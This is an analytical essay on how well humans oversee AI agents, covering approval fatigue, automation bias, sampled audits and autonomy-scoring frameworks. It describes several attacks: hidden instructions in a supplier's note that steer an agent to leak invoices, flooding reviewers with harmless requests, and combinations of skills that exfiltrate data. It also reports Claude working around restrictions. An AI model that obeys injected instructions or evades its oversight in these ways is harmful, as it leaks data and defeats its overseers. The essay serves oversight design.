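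Automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine, can lead people to follow wrong advice, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls an error of commission, or to miss a problem the machine didn't flag, which it calls an error of omission. Complacency is checking less because the machine has usually been right. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias and complacency in experts as well as novices, and training did little to prevent them. People became vigilant again when the machine's reliability varied. A company should therefore expect r to fall as its agent improves, because reviewers will see fewer errors.

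Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later studied it in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Part of each gap may exist because correct suggestions improved the radiologists' ratings.

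Even people trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. In a 2025 trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases after taking a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors chose to use the recommendations.

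The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Approval prompts also make disagreeing more work than agreeing, since approving takes one click while rejecting usually means explaining what to do instead.

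*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies but not in four others. Many of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. The bias was absent or much weaker when experts did work that resembled their own jobs. The mammography results are an exception, but a company's employees may still be less prone to the bias than paid online workers.

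### Reviewing an agent's actions

Approving an agent's action can be harder than checking a diagnosis because the evidence may be many steps back. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that an approver has to track the agent's plan, its earlier actions and its current state while anticipating side effects. Current interfaces aren't designed to support this.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and it then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has allowed both the tool and the recipient, so only the file's history reveals the problem.

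Eighty volunteers each used one of four interfaces to make 12 approval decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's restrictions.

| What the reviewer saw | Bad actions caught | Good actions rejected | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
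| The same facts, organised to show the action's combined effect | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came with the extra information. The further gain from reorganising it is uncertain, because the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points is compatible with no effect. Reviewers with the reorganised facts missed 7 of the 30 violations that depended on a chain of steps, as many as reviewers with the log.

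The formula with r leaves out the good actions that reviewers reject, which can outnumber the errors they catch. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are wrong. At the rates in the table, reviewers using the best interface instead of the short description would catch 31 more errors, but they would also reject about 580 more good actions and spend 47 more hours. If an error costs $200 and an hour costs $36, the best interface is worthwhile as long as a wrongly rejected action costs less than about $8. Reviewers would probably reject fewer good actions if only 1% of actions were bad, but they might also catch fewer of the bad ones.

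A clearer display can also make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, one participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping basket and believed it, although the basket held only two. Ten of twelve attempts to compare the prices of an aquarium's annual passes and daily tickets ended with a wrong result. The researchers then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

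### Approval fatigue

People also pay less attention to each request as the number of requests grows, an effect called *approval fatigue*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of this effect. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

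Anthropic gave the same commands to the product's automated permission check, which blocked 937 of them. The testers rejected 6 of the 116 that the check allowed, or about 5%. Adding the testers' review to the check would therefore have raised the number of dangerous commands caught from 937 to 943.

These figures may understate what developers catch in their own work. The testers weren't protecting their own code, and the survey of automation-bias studies suggests that people are less careful in that situation. Anthropic also published the results to justify replacing manual approval with the automated check. But its data from ordinary use fits the same pattern. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Most prompts are harmless, so the high approval rate proves little by itself. The contrast with plans may show that people push back on decisions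 they care about, although a user can also reject a safe plan because they want something else.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully read most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%. Of the users who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice, 70% often approved without close review, compared with 43% of the others. This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. Without that adjustment, the gap might only have reflected heavy users hearing of more incidents and approving more carelessly. The sample was not representative, and users reported their own behavior.

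Fatigue eventually leads people to turn approval prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for the user to judge the action (some reports had both problems). For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

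A company can therefore make an agent less safe by having it ask more often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion by modeling a reviewer who tires. In its model, the safest policy escalates only some actions. The paper didn't test this on people, but an example shows how it could happen. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day and 4 are wrong, including 3 of the 20 that look riskiest. A reviewer who sees only those 20 and catches 60% of errors will stop 1.8 errors a day on average. If the same reviewer sees all 200 and catches 10%, they will stop 0.4. Each extra question takes time to answer and makes the reviewer less likely to catch errors in the others. An attacker can exploit this by flooding the reviewer with harmless requests, a danger that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes.

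### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) describes how people supervise agents in everyday use. It covers Claude Code sessions and a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command) by agents that other companies and developers had built on Claude. The table's first two rows compare new and experienced users of Claude Code, and the third compares simple and complex tasks done by the other agents.

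| Measure | New users or simple tasks | Experienced users or complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |
| Tool calls with some human involvement | 87% | 67% |

A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

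Anthropic interprets the first two rows as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but not every interruption catches an error. People interrupted most often to supply missing context or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input. The study doesn't measure how many harmful actions people stopped, so it can't show whether monitoring the agent works better than approving each action.

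Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not have stopped at the right moments.

About 8,000 of the sampled tool calls, or 0.8%, appeared to be irreversible, such as emailing a customer. The share of tasks that include an irreversible action could be much larger. For example, if every task took 50 calls and included at most one irreversible action, 40% of tasks would include one. Software development also made up nearly half the sample, and each repeated file edit counts as a separate call.

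Claude assigned the labels for complexity, human involvement and reversibility, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the underlying data by hand. When they validated the method, Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the 87% and 67% figures for human involvement are upper limits. Claude also couldn't reliably tell real actions from tests, or see later review in a customer's own systems. The data covers one vendor over a few months. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing a setting they never liked. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

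In its August update, Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and that 62% of users had at some point switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. These measures differ from February's, so they don't show whether the earlier trend continued. Anthropic also made its automated check the default on several plans in August, so later figures will be a weaker measure of what users choose.

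### Approving every action or auditing a sample

People can set limits on what an AI system may do and audit a sample of its actions afterwards, instead of approving each one. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers already set limits beforehand, plan with the agent, watch it work and review the results.

Whether auditors catch more errors than approvers depends on how many actions they audit and how carefully. If they check a fraction s of the actions and catch a fraction q of the errors in that sample, they catch s × q of all errors. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day. If approvers catch 13.6% of errors, as in Anthropic's test, and auditors catch 80% of those in their sample, the auditors have to check 170 actions to catch as many. Even if they spend five times as long on each action, they need less total time than approvers reviewing all 1,000.

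But an approver stops an error before it happens, while an auditor finds it afterwards, so the comparison is fair only for actions that someone can still undo by the time of the audit. Auditing 20% of irreversible disclosures would show how often the agent leaks data but wouldn't prevent the leaks it found. An audit can still help prevent later errors by uncovering a shared cause. If one fault makes 1% of account suspensions wrong, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one wrong suspension, and fixing the fault prevents more of them.

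*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes that at high volume, auditing a sample of the actions an agent takes within set limits catches more errors than requiring approval for every action. This is still a hypothesis. A good test would give two groups of reviewers the same agent, the same limits and the same total working time. One group would decide whether to approve each action, and the other would audit a random sample. Researchers would plant errors at a fixed rate, repeat the test at several volumes, and count the errors each group caught early enough to undo. The hypothesis would gain support if the auditors caught more than the approvers as volume rose. By the paper's own account, it would be refuted if the approvers kept up their catch rate.

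The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test suggests that approvers don't stay attentive. But none of the experiments described here measured auditors on the same task, and auditors who rarely find an error may also get bored.

Other studies of alternatives to approval have had mixed results. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent in a study of 48 participants. The agent took fewer problematic actions under plan-based supervision, but people weren't correspondingly better at stopping those that occurred. This supports putting effort into the agent's limits instead of relying on someone to step in.

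Setting good limits is also hard. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who don't work in software supervise a simulated assistant for a day. It proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of those seven. Another group first wrote their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and blocked about 40%.

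The rules set few real limits, because 81% of them only required the assistant to ask for approval. When it asked about an action that went too far, people who had written rules approved it 67% of the time, versus 40% in the group without rules. Writing rules may have made people feel protected, but the experiment can't show this. Some people in the rule-writing group also joined later, without random assignment. Going beyond the request isn't always harmful, as most people in every group were happy for the assistant to call the airport and confirm a flight.

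In a third group, a model approved routine actions and left ten for people to review, including all seven that went too far. People in this group blocked 53.9% of the seven, so seeing fewer requests didn't make them stricter. A session with at most 18 requests may be too short for fatigue to matter.

Auditing also requires records. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they log or audit their agent's actions, so most would have to set up a log before switching to sampling.

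### Conditions for effective review

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* lists conditions for effective review and a way to measure each. The main ones are in the table.

| Condition | What the reviewer needs | Measurable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The ability to do the task without the agent, kept up by practice | Share of planted errors caught when working unaided |
| Time | Longer than a careful check takes | Median review time against the time available, and the length of the queue |
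| Information | The evidence, where it came from, how unsure the agent is and what limits apply | Share of decision records with something missing |
| Independent judgment | A chance to form a view before seeing the agent's answer | Share of decisions with a view recorded first, and how often it differs from the agent's |
| Vigilance | Enough errors to find that checking seems worthwhile | Share of planted errors caught, tracked over time |
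| Power to stop | A tested way to halt the agent before the harm is done | Time taken to halt it in drills |

Passi and Singh (2026) give a similar list in *The Oversight Fallacy*, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. According to a summary by the Social Science Research Council, they found that people need to know what the system can do, see what it is doing, control it and intervene in time.

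Approval prompts most obviously fail the condition that the reviewer form a view first, because they begin with the agent's answer. On the support desk, the software could show an employee the customer's message and account, ask what they would do, and only then show the agent's proposal to delete the account. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that making people decide first reduces over-reliance on AI. It also notes that explanations help when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone, and can otherwise increase over-reliance. Deciding first takes longer, so it makes more sense for deletions than for edits to a draft.

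Planted errors are the most useful of these measures because they give a direct estimate of r. The company inserts known errors into the queue, makes sure that approving one has no real effect, and counts how many of them the reviewers reject. A precise estimate requires a fair number of planted errors. If reviewers catch 25 of 50, the true rate could be from about 36% to 64%. The estimate will also be too high if the planted errors are more obvious than real ones, so the company should base them on mistakes the agent has made.

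## How the factors combine

The five factors often support different levels of autonomy. For example, the law may reserve an action for a person even if the action is familiar, easy to undo and almost certainly right. A deployer therefore needs a way to combine the five assessments into one autonomy level.

Suppose a company scores three of its agent's actions from 1 to 5 on each factor, where 5 most favours autonomy. A 5 for stakes means an error would do little harm, and a 5 for novelty means the situation is familiar. The three actions are emailing a settlement offer that a customer can accept at once, deleting duplicate records from a database with a tested backup, and rejecting a loan application where the law requires a person to decide.

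| Action | Reversibility | Stakes | Novelty | Confidence | Law | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email a settlement offer | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1 |
| Delete duplicate records | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.0 | 2 |
| Reject a loan | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3.4 | 1 |

### Averages, worst scores and expected costs

The simplest method is to average the scores. If the agent may act alone whenever the mean is at least 3, it takes all three actions, including the illegal one, the loan rejection. The rejection passes partly because its confidence score is 5. With a score of 2, its mean would be 2.8 and it would go to a person, although the law is the same in both cases. A higher cutoff doesn't solve the problem, because an illegal action with perfect scores on the other four factors has a mean of 4.2. Any cutoff that lets the agent delete the duplicates also lets it take that illegal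 action.

A company can instead judge each action by its lowest score. With the same cutoff of 3, all three actions go to a person. This stops the illegal loan rejection, but it also stops the deletion, because its stakes score is 2. Without the backup, the deletion's reversibility might drop from 4 to 2, but its lowest score would still be 2, so no cutoff can separate a deletion with a backup from one without. Taking the lowest score makes sense when every part has to work, which is why POLAR rates a recovery plan by its weakest step. It makes less sense here, because a good backup partly makes up for high stakes.

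A better method is to apply the legal limits first and then compare the expected loss from each remaining option. The agent is not legally allowed to reject the loan, so an employee with real authority over the application must consider it, however confident the agent is.

For the settlement offer, suppose that a wrong offer costs $4,000 on average, the agent is right 99% of the time, and a lawyer's review costs $20. Acting alone has an expected cost of 1% × $4,000 = $40, so the agent should ask if the lawyer would catch every wrong offer. If the lawyer catches only half of them, the missed errors add an expected $20 to the cost of the review, and asking also costs $40.

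Suppose a wrong deletion costs $5,000 if it isn't repaired, but the backup lets staff repair 98% of wrong deletions in time for $50 each. A wrong deletion then costs $149 on average. If the agent is right 98% of the time, acting alone costs an average of $2.98 per deletion, less than a $5 review. Without the backup, acting alone would cost $100. So the agent should ask about the settlement offer but not about the deletion, even though it is more confident about the offer.

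| Action | Mean of at least 3 | Lowest score of at least 3 | Legal limits, then expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email a settlement offer | Agent acts alone | Agent asks | Agent asks |
| Delete duplicate records | Agent acts alone | Agent asks | Agent acts alone |
| Reject a loan | Agent acts alone | Agent asks | A person decides |

The cost comparison requires estimates that the company may not have. Scores also depend on estimates, but hide them. An equally weighted average, for example, assumes that an extra point of confidence always makes up for a lost point of reversibility, which nobody has measured. If a company can't estimate the costs even roughly, basing the level of autonomy on the worst score is safer than averaging, as long as people don't get so many requests that they stop reading them.

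### Published risk scores

*AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) uses a weighted average to produce a risk score from 0 to 100. Under its sample thresholds, the system automatically approves actions scoring below 30, escalates those scoring 60 or more to a person, and applies other safeguards in between. If the five factors were equally weighted inputs, an illegal action with no risk on the other four would score 20 and be approved automatically. *AURA* adds a second measure of how unevenly the risk is spread, and this action would score 80 out of 100 on it. The paper recommends a targeted review when a low average hides one large risk. This would catch the illegal action, but only if the software acts on the second measure, and the sample thresholds use only the average.

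*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) also averages its ratings, which run from 1 to 3 and cover autonomy, reversibility, the spread of possible harm and how fast the agent's policy changes. It proposes mandatory controls for agents that average 2.5 or more. With equal weights, an agent with the riskiest rating of 3 for both autonomy and reversibility, a 2 for spread and a 1 for policy change would average 2.25, so the controls would not be mandatory.

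*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) classifies an agent by its worst score. It rates the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, and a single 3 puts it in the highest risk tier. Liu and colleagues argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk one. One of their examples, a decision-support tool that only gives advice, averages 1.42 but is in the highest tier because it may handle regulated data.

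The drawback of this approach is that one score can determine the result. Of the seven example agents, four are in the highest tier and none is in the lowest. An agent for purchases and payments is in the middle tier, below the tool that only gives advice, because it scores 1 for authority to act. Under the framework's own criteria, agents that can carry out full transactions score 3, which would have put it in the highest tier. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring is subjective.

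Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a mixed formula for financial firms:

R = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tools.

Impact runs from 1 to 10 and autonomy from 1 to 5. The tools score adds up the agent's tools, weighted by how much damage each type can do, and is capped at 20. Without that cap, many harmless tools could make an agent look dangerous. A read-only search agent with 60 tools gets 32 under a plain sum and 9.2 under this formula. The formula's maximum is 38. Agents scoring at least 28.5 are in the top tier, and those below 15.2 are in the bottom tier.

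The formula gives too much weight to human approval. An agent that has the highest possible impact and tools score but needs approval for every action scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14, which puts it in the bottom tier. That would be reasonable if reviewers caught nearly every error, but the testers in Anthropic's experiment rejected only 14% of dangerous commands.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025) multiplies four ratings: how critical the system is, its autonomy, its permissions and how far harm could spread. Its examples range from a content helper that scores 1 to an agent that scores 48 because it can change access rules in a live system. Multiplying approximates expected harm better than adding does, because halving any one factor halves the result. But low ratings on other factors can still reduce the effect of a high one, and no multiplier can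 represent a legal ban. Most of these scores also take autonomy as an input, so a deployer choosing an autonomy level has to calculate the score for each candidate level.

### The rule in "Builder, Defender, Breaker"

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* sets the highest permissible level of autonomy by which conditions are met rather than by a total score. It leaves the definitions of "low" and "high" for each condition to the person accountable for the system.

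| Highest level | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4: the machine acts, and people learn of it later or not at all | Undo is automatic and fast, consequences are low, a reliable independent check exists, and attackers have little influence | Removing duplicate security alerts |
| 3: the machine acts within an envelope, and a person can veto | Undo is easy or a good independent check exists, and there is no time for review. Alternatively, the action meets all but one of the level 4 conditions | Blocking an internet address, with automatic expiry |
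| 2: a person approves each action | Consequences are high or undo is hard, and there is time for an informed review | Merging generated code that handles logins |
| 1: the machine advises | No good independent check exists, and either consequences or exposure to attackers is high | Interpreting odd behaviour in a control system that an attacker may have influenced |
| Always a person | Changing the system's requirements or an action envelope, accepting remaining risk, retraining or replacing a model, disabling a safeguard, signing off an incident | – |

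Some details can change an action's level. For example, the agent may disconnect a live computer at level 3 only if automatic restoration exists and someone has tested it. Otherwise, the action drops to level 2.

The table's rows overlap, and the paper doesn't explain which one takes priority. Suppose an agent emails a customer the shop's opening hours. Errors do little harm, software can check the hours, and attackers have no influence, but nobody can unsend the email. The action meets all but one of the level 4 conditions, which allows level 3, yet "undo is hard" also puts it in level 2. The conflict is more serious when an agent remotely wipes a stolen laptop. If a reliable check confirms the theft and there is no time for review, the table allows level 3, but elsewhere the paper requires every action inside an envelope to be reversible. A company that adopts the rule needs to settle such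 conflicts beforehand.

Of the three scored actions, the settlement offer is at level 2 under the rule because it is hard to undo and there is time for review. The deletion can reach level 3 if ordinary software can confirm that the records are duplicates, since its high stakes are then all that keeps it from level 4. The loan rejection is also at level 2 if the lender can check it independently, so a clerk could approve the rejection. The clerk's approval may not satisfy a law that requires real human involvement. The rule has no condition for such laws, so a deployer has to apply the legal limits first.

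### Time, independent checks and attackers

The rule includes three factors that are not among the five, and each can change the answer.

Sometimes there is no time for a person to approve an action, so the agent can only act within its action envelope or do nothing. For example, if someone is trying stolen passwords on thousands of accounts, the agent could be allowed to lock the accounts for an hour, because staff can undo that, but not to delete them.

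An independent check can catch even confident errors, but how many it catches depends on whether the agent and the checker fail on the same cases. Suppose half of all cases are easy and half are hard. The agent makes no errors on easy cases and gets 4% of hard ones wrong. The checker misses no errors in easy cases and 20% of errors in hard ones. Averaged over all cases, the agent's error rate is 2% and the checker's miss rate is 10%, so a company that assumed independence would expect undetected errors in 2% × 10% = 0.2% of cases. But all the agent's errors are in hard cases, where the checker misses 20%, so the actual rate is 2% × 20% = 0.4%.

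*Builder, Defender, Breaker* calls the actual rate divided by the expected rate the *coincident-failure ratio*. Here it is 2. A company can estimate it by comparing how often the checker misses the agent's errors with how often it misses errors from other sources. A ratio close to 1 means the check is independent, and a higher ratio means the checker and the agent share blind spots.

Using several models prevents only some errors, because the models can make the same mistakes. In an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, AI coding agents wrote 48 versions of one program. Majority votes among three versions reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131, but the versions still failed together much more often than independent ones would. Ordinary software that compares two records field by field doesn't share a language model's mistakes, but it can't check whether the company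 has defined a duplicate correctly. If a father and son have the same name and address, the software may confirm a deletion that destroys the son's record.

An error rate measured on ordinary requests is an unreliable guide to how an agent will perform against attackers. Suppose an agent wrongly approves one in 1,000 ordinary refund requests. A fraudster who discovers a message that fools it can send that message 500 times, and nearly all of those requests may succeed. A daily limit on total refunds would still contain the loss, because the fraudster can't change the limit by writing a better message. Under the rule, a human always decides whether to retrain a model, partly because an attacker who corrupts the training data can affect every later decision.

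### Starting from what the system can do

*Separating Capability from Permission*, by staff at the oil company ExxonMobil, describes a process in which reviewers first assess the highest level of autonomy at which the system could technically work, then choose a lower level if the risk is unacceptable. If the risk is unacceptable even at the lowest level, the developers have to redesign the system.

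ExxonMobil runs two of its systems one level below their capability. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could complete whole repairs unsupervised, but a person supervises it and approves consequential actions, because a badly chosen repair can corrupt other data. The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision, but it only gives advice. Staff can check the first system's output against reliable data and undo its repairs. They often have no such data for the second system, and a wrongly sized piece of equipment is hard to correct once it is installed in a well.

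This approach prevents a company from raising an agent's autonomy just because a better model has come out. Its weakness is that the company must still rely on its existing risk questionnaire to judge whether the risk is acceptable. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) also avoid a formula. *Intelligent AI Delegation* lists eleven task characteristics that matter for delegation, including reversibility, legal constraints and how easily someone can check the result. In their view, fixed checks suit stable conditions, but people need to step in as problems arise when conditions are uncertain.

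### How the factors affect one another

A change in one factor can alter how much another matters. In the deletion example, the backup reduces the cost of an error from $5,000 to $149. Adding up separate scores misses this interaction because it treats each factor's effect as fixed.

Novelty can make both the agent's confidence and the backup less reliable. Suppose the company moves to a new database where customer records link to payment histories. The agent still reports 98% confidence, but it now mistakes some linked records for duplicates and is right only 90% of the time. The backup, which staff tested on the old database, restores the records on the new one but often loses the links, so it repairs only half of the wrong deletions.

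| Situation | Agent right | Average cost of a wrong deletion | Cost of acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old database | 98% | $149 | $2.98 |
| Agent less accurate | 90% | $149 | $14.90 |
| Backup less reliable | 98% | $2,525 | $50.50 |
| Both problems | 90% | $2,525 | $252.50 |

The first problem makes acting alone 5 times as expensive, and the second makes it about 17 times as expensive. These effects multiply, so together they make it about 85 times as expensive, and a $5 review is now clearly worthwhile. Averaging the scores would still let the agent act alone, because lowering the novelty score from 5 to 1 and leaving the others unchanged only reduces the mean from 4.0 to 3.2. The company should test the old confidence record and the old backup in the new database before using them there.

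Reversible errors can also become hard to reverse when there are many of them. If an employee needs ten minutes to restore a wrongly suspended account, one mistake is a minor problem. But if a fault suspends 5,000 accounts, ten employees working eight-hour days would need more than ten days to restore them all, and the last customers would be without their accounts throughout. So the number of actions an agent may take before anyone checks them should depend on how many the company can undo in time.

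### Sequences of actions

A long task can fail even when every step is reliable. If each of 50 independent steps succeeds 99% of the time, all 50 succeed only about 60% of the time. The chance falls below half at 69 steps, according to a calculation in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026).

High reliability limits an agent to much shorter tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) models an agent as having a constant risk of failure per unit of work, measured by how long a person would take. Under this model, an agent that completes half of all ten-hour tasks would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about nine minutes, and 99.9% only on tasks of less than a minute. An agent described as able to do ten-hour tasks may therefore be too unreliable to do an hour's work unattended.

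In tests, models have done both worse and better than the simple formula predicts. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models on tasks of different lengths. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks but only 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, for which the formula predicts 33.0%. The paper suggests that agents tend to persist in their mistakes. Across all ten models, however, the average fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, while the formula applied to that average predicts about 34%. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) advises companies to plan for less reliability than the formula predicts. This is sensible before an irreversible action, but these averages don't support it as a general rule.

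An agent's ability to recover from errors may matter more than how often it makes them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that an older coding agent, running on GPT-4, eventually completed 90.5% of its edits, but only 57.2% after an edit had failed. This gap may exist partly because hard tasks cause more failed edits. Even so, if checks catch and repair 80% of errors as they occur, the failure rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the 50-step task succeeds about 90% of the time instead of 60%.

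Confidence in an agent's last step should depend on the steps before it. Suppose an agent emails a customer after 49 steps of research, and each of the 50 steps has an independent 99% chance of being right. The email is right only if the research is too, so the chance that it is right is about 60%. A company should therefore put its most careful check just before the first action that it can't undo, and the reviewer should check the work behind that action as well as the action itself.

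A sequence of steps can also cause harm when no single step is wrong. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) calls a privacy harm *compositional* if each act is harmless by itself but the sequence moves someone's personal information somewhere it can hurt them. A careful reviewer checking one step at a time could spot small risks that accumulate, but would correctly approve every step of a compositional harm.

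Many combinations could allow this. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) examined 211,575 pairs of individually safe add-on "skills" for agents. About 22% of the pairs matched a forbidden combination, most often because one skill could read files and the other could send data out. According to the study, not all of these pairs are exploitable, and the 22% measures what the skills would make possible rather than how often data actually leaked.

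A long sequence may be only slightly more dangerous than a short one. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) tracked what groups of agents disclosed over up to 20 turns. Total disclosure grew with length, but about 62% of first-time disclosures happened between the first and third turns, and later turns added little. A company that starts watching for leaks only once a conversation is long would miss most of them.

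Small steps can also add up to a financial commitment. An agent might ask a supplier for a quote, accept its standard terms and confirm a delivery date. Each message looks routine, but together they could form a binding $20,000 order. A limit on individual payments wouldn't stop this, because the agent hasn't paid anything yet. The company needs a limit on total commitments and software that tracks them across the whole task.

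When agents pass work to other agents, there may be nobody looking at the whole sequence. Tomašev and colleagues warn that each agent may follow any instruction that doesn't break a fixed rule, so a harmful request passes down the chain unchallenged. They want agents to question requests that are technically allowed but ambiguous in context. When an agent fails its tests, a system proposed by Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj automatically blocks every agent that depends on the failed agent's output, directly or through others. In a simulation with 17 agents, one failure blocked 6 others and left 10 running. This limits the spread of a known failure, but the system can't respond to failures that the tests miss.

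*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that people cannot approve every step in long chains of actions. It recommends that people make decisions at set points, chosen according to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Those points should include any step that completes a disclosure or a commitment, even if it looks minor.

### The case against full autonomy

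Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, however good the safeguards around particular actions. By "fully autonomous" they mean able to write and run code beyond predefined constraints. A card-fraud system that declines payments without human review is unsupervised, but it isn't fully autonomous in this sense because it can't rewrite its own task. Their table of agent levels uses a broader definition, putting any agent that creates and runs new code at the top, which would include a coding agent in a sealed test environment. The argument is more convincing under the first, narrower definition.

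The first premise of "Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" is that risks to people grow as users give up control. The paper bases this on descriptions of agents from products, surveys and news articles, and on an assessment of how autonomy affects 14 values, including privacy, safety and efficiency. It also found that autonomy could bring benefits, especially in assistance and efficiency. The premise is plausible, but it rests on judgement rather than measured harm. It also assumes that users have real control to give up, but someone who approves every request without reading it loses little control when the requests stop.

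They also argue that safe operations can combine in harmful ways, and that an agent might get around its safeguards or expose a flaw in how people specified them. The research on sequences supports the concern about combinations, and Anthropic's reports of Claude working around restrictions support the one about safeguards. But a person who approves one step at a time can also miss a harmful combination, so these are reasons to limit an agent's reach as well as to keep a person involved.

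Mitchell and colleagues use a false alarm in 1980 to illustrate the value of human judgement. Computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. But they had independent evidence and every reason to look at it. Someone who could see only the faulty computer's output and an "approve" button would have been much less useful.

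The last premise is that full autonomy has no clear benefit to weigh against these risks. In response to the claim that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-level abilities, could help with problems such as climate change and hunger, Mitchell and colleagues argue that people should keep some control over such a system too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes a real benefit of unsupervised work. In a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, the rules banned human help. AI systems found 54 of 63 planted security flaws and 18 previously unknown ones in real software, at an average cost of about $152 per task. But they worked within the competition's limits, so the result supports leaving agents unsupervised inside fixed limits, not removing those limits.

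This is also the main argument for bounded autonomy over nominal approval. If software enforces an envelope that excludes deletion, the agent can't delete an account even when nobody is paying attention. An approval prompt prevents only the wrong deletions that a reviewer notices. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* reserves three jobs for people: deciding what the system is for, answering for what it does, and being able to stop it. None of them requires approving individual actions. However, an envelope covers only the harms its author foresaw, while an attentive reviewer may notice others.

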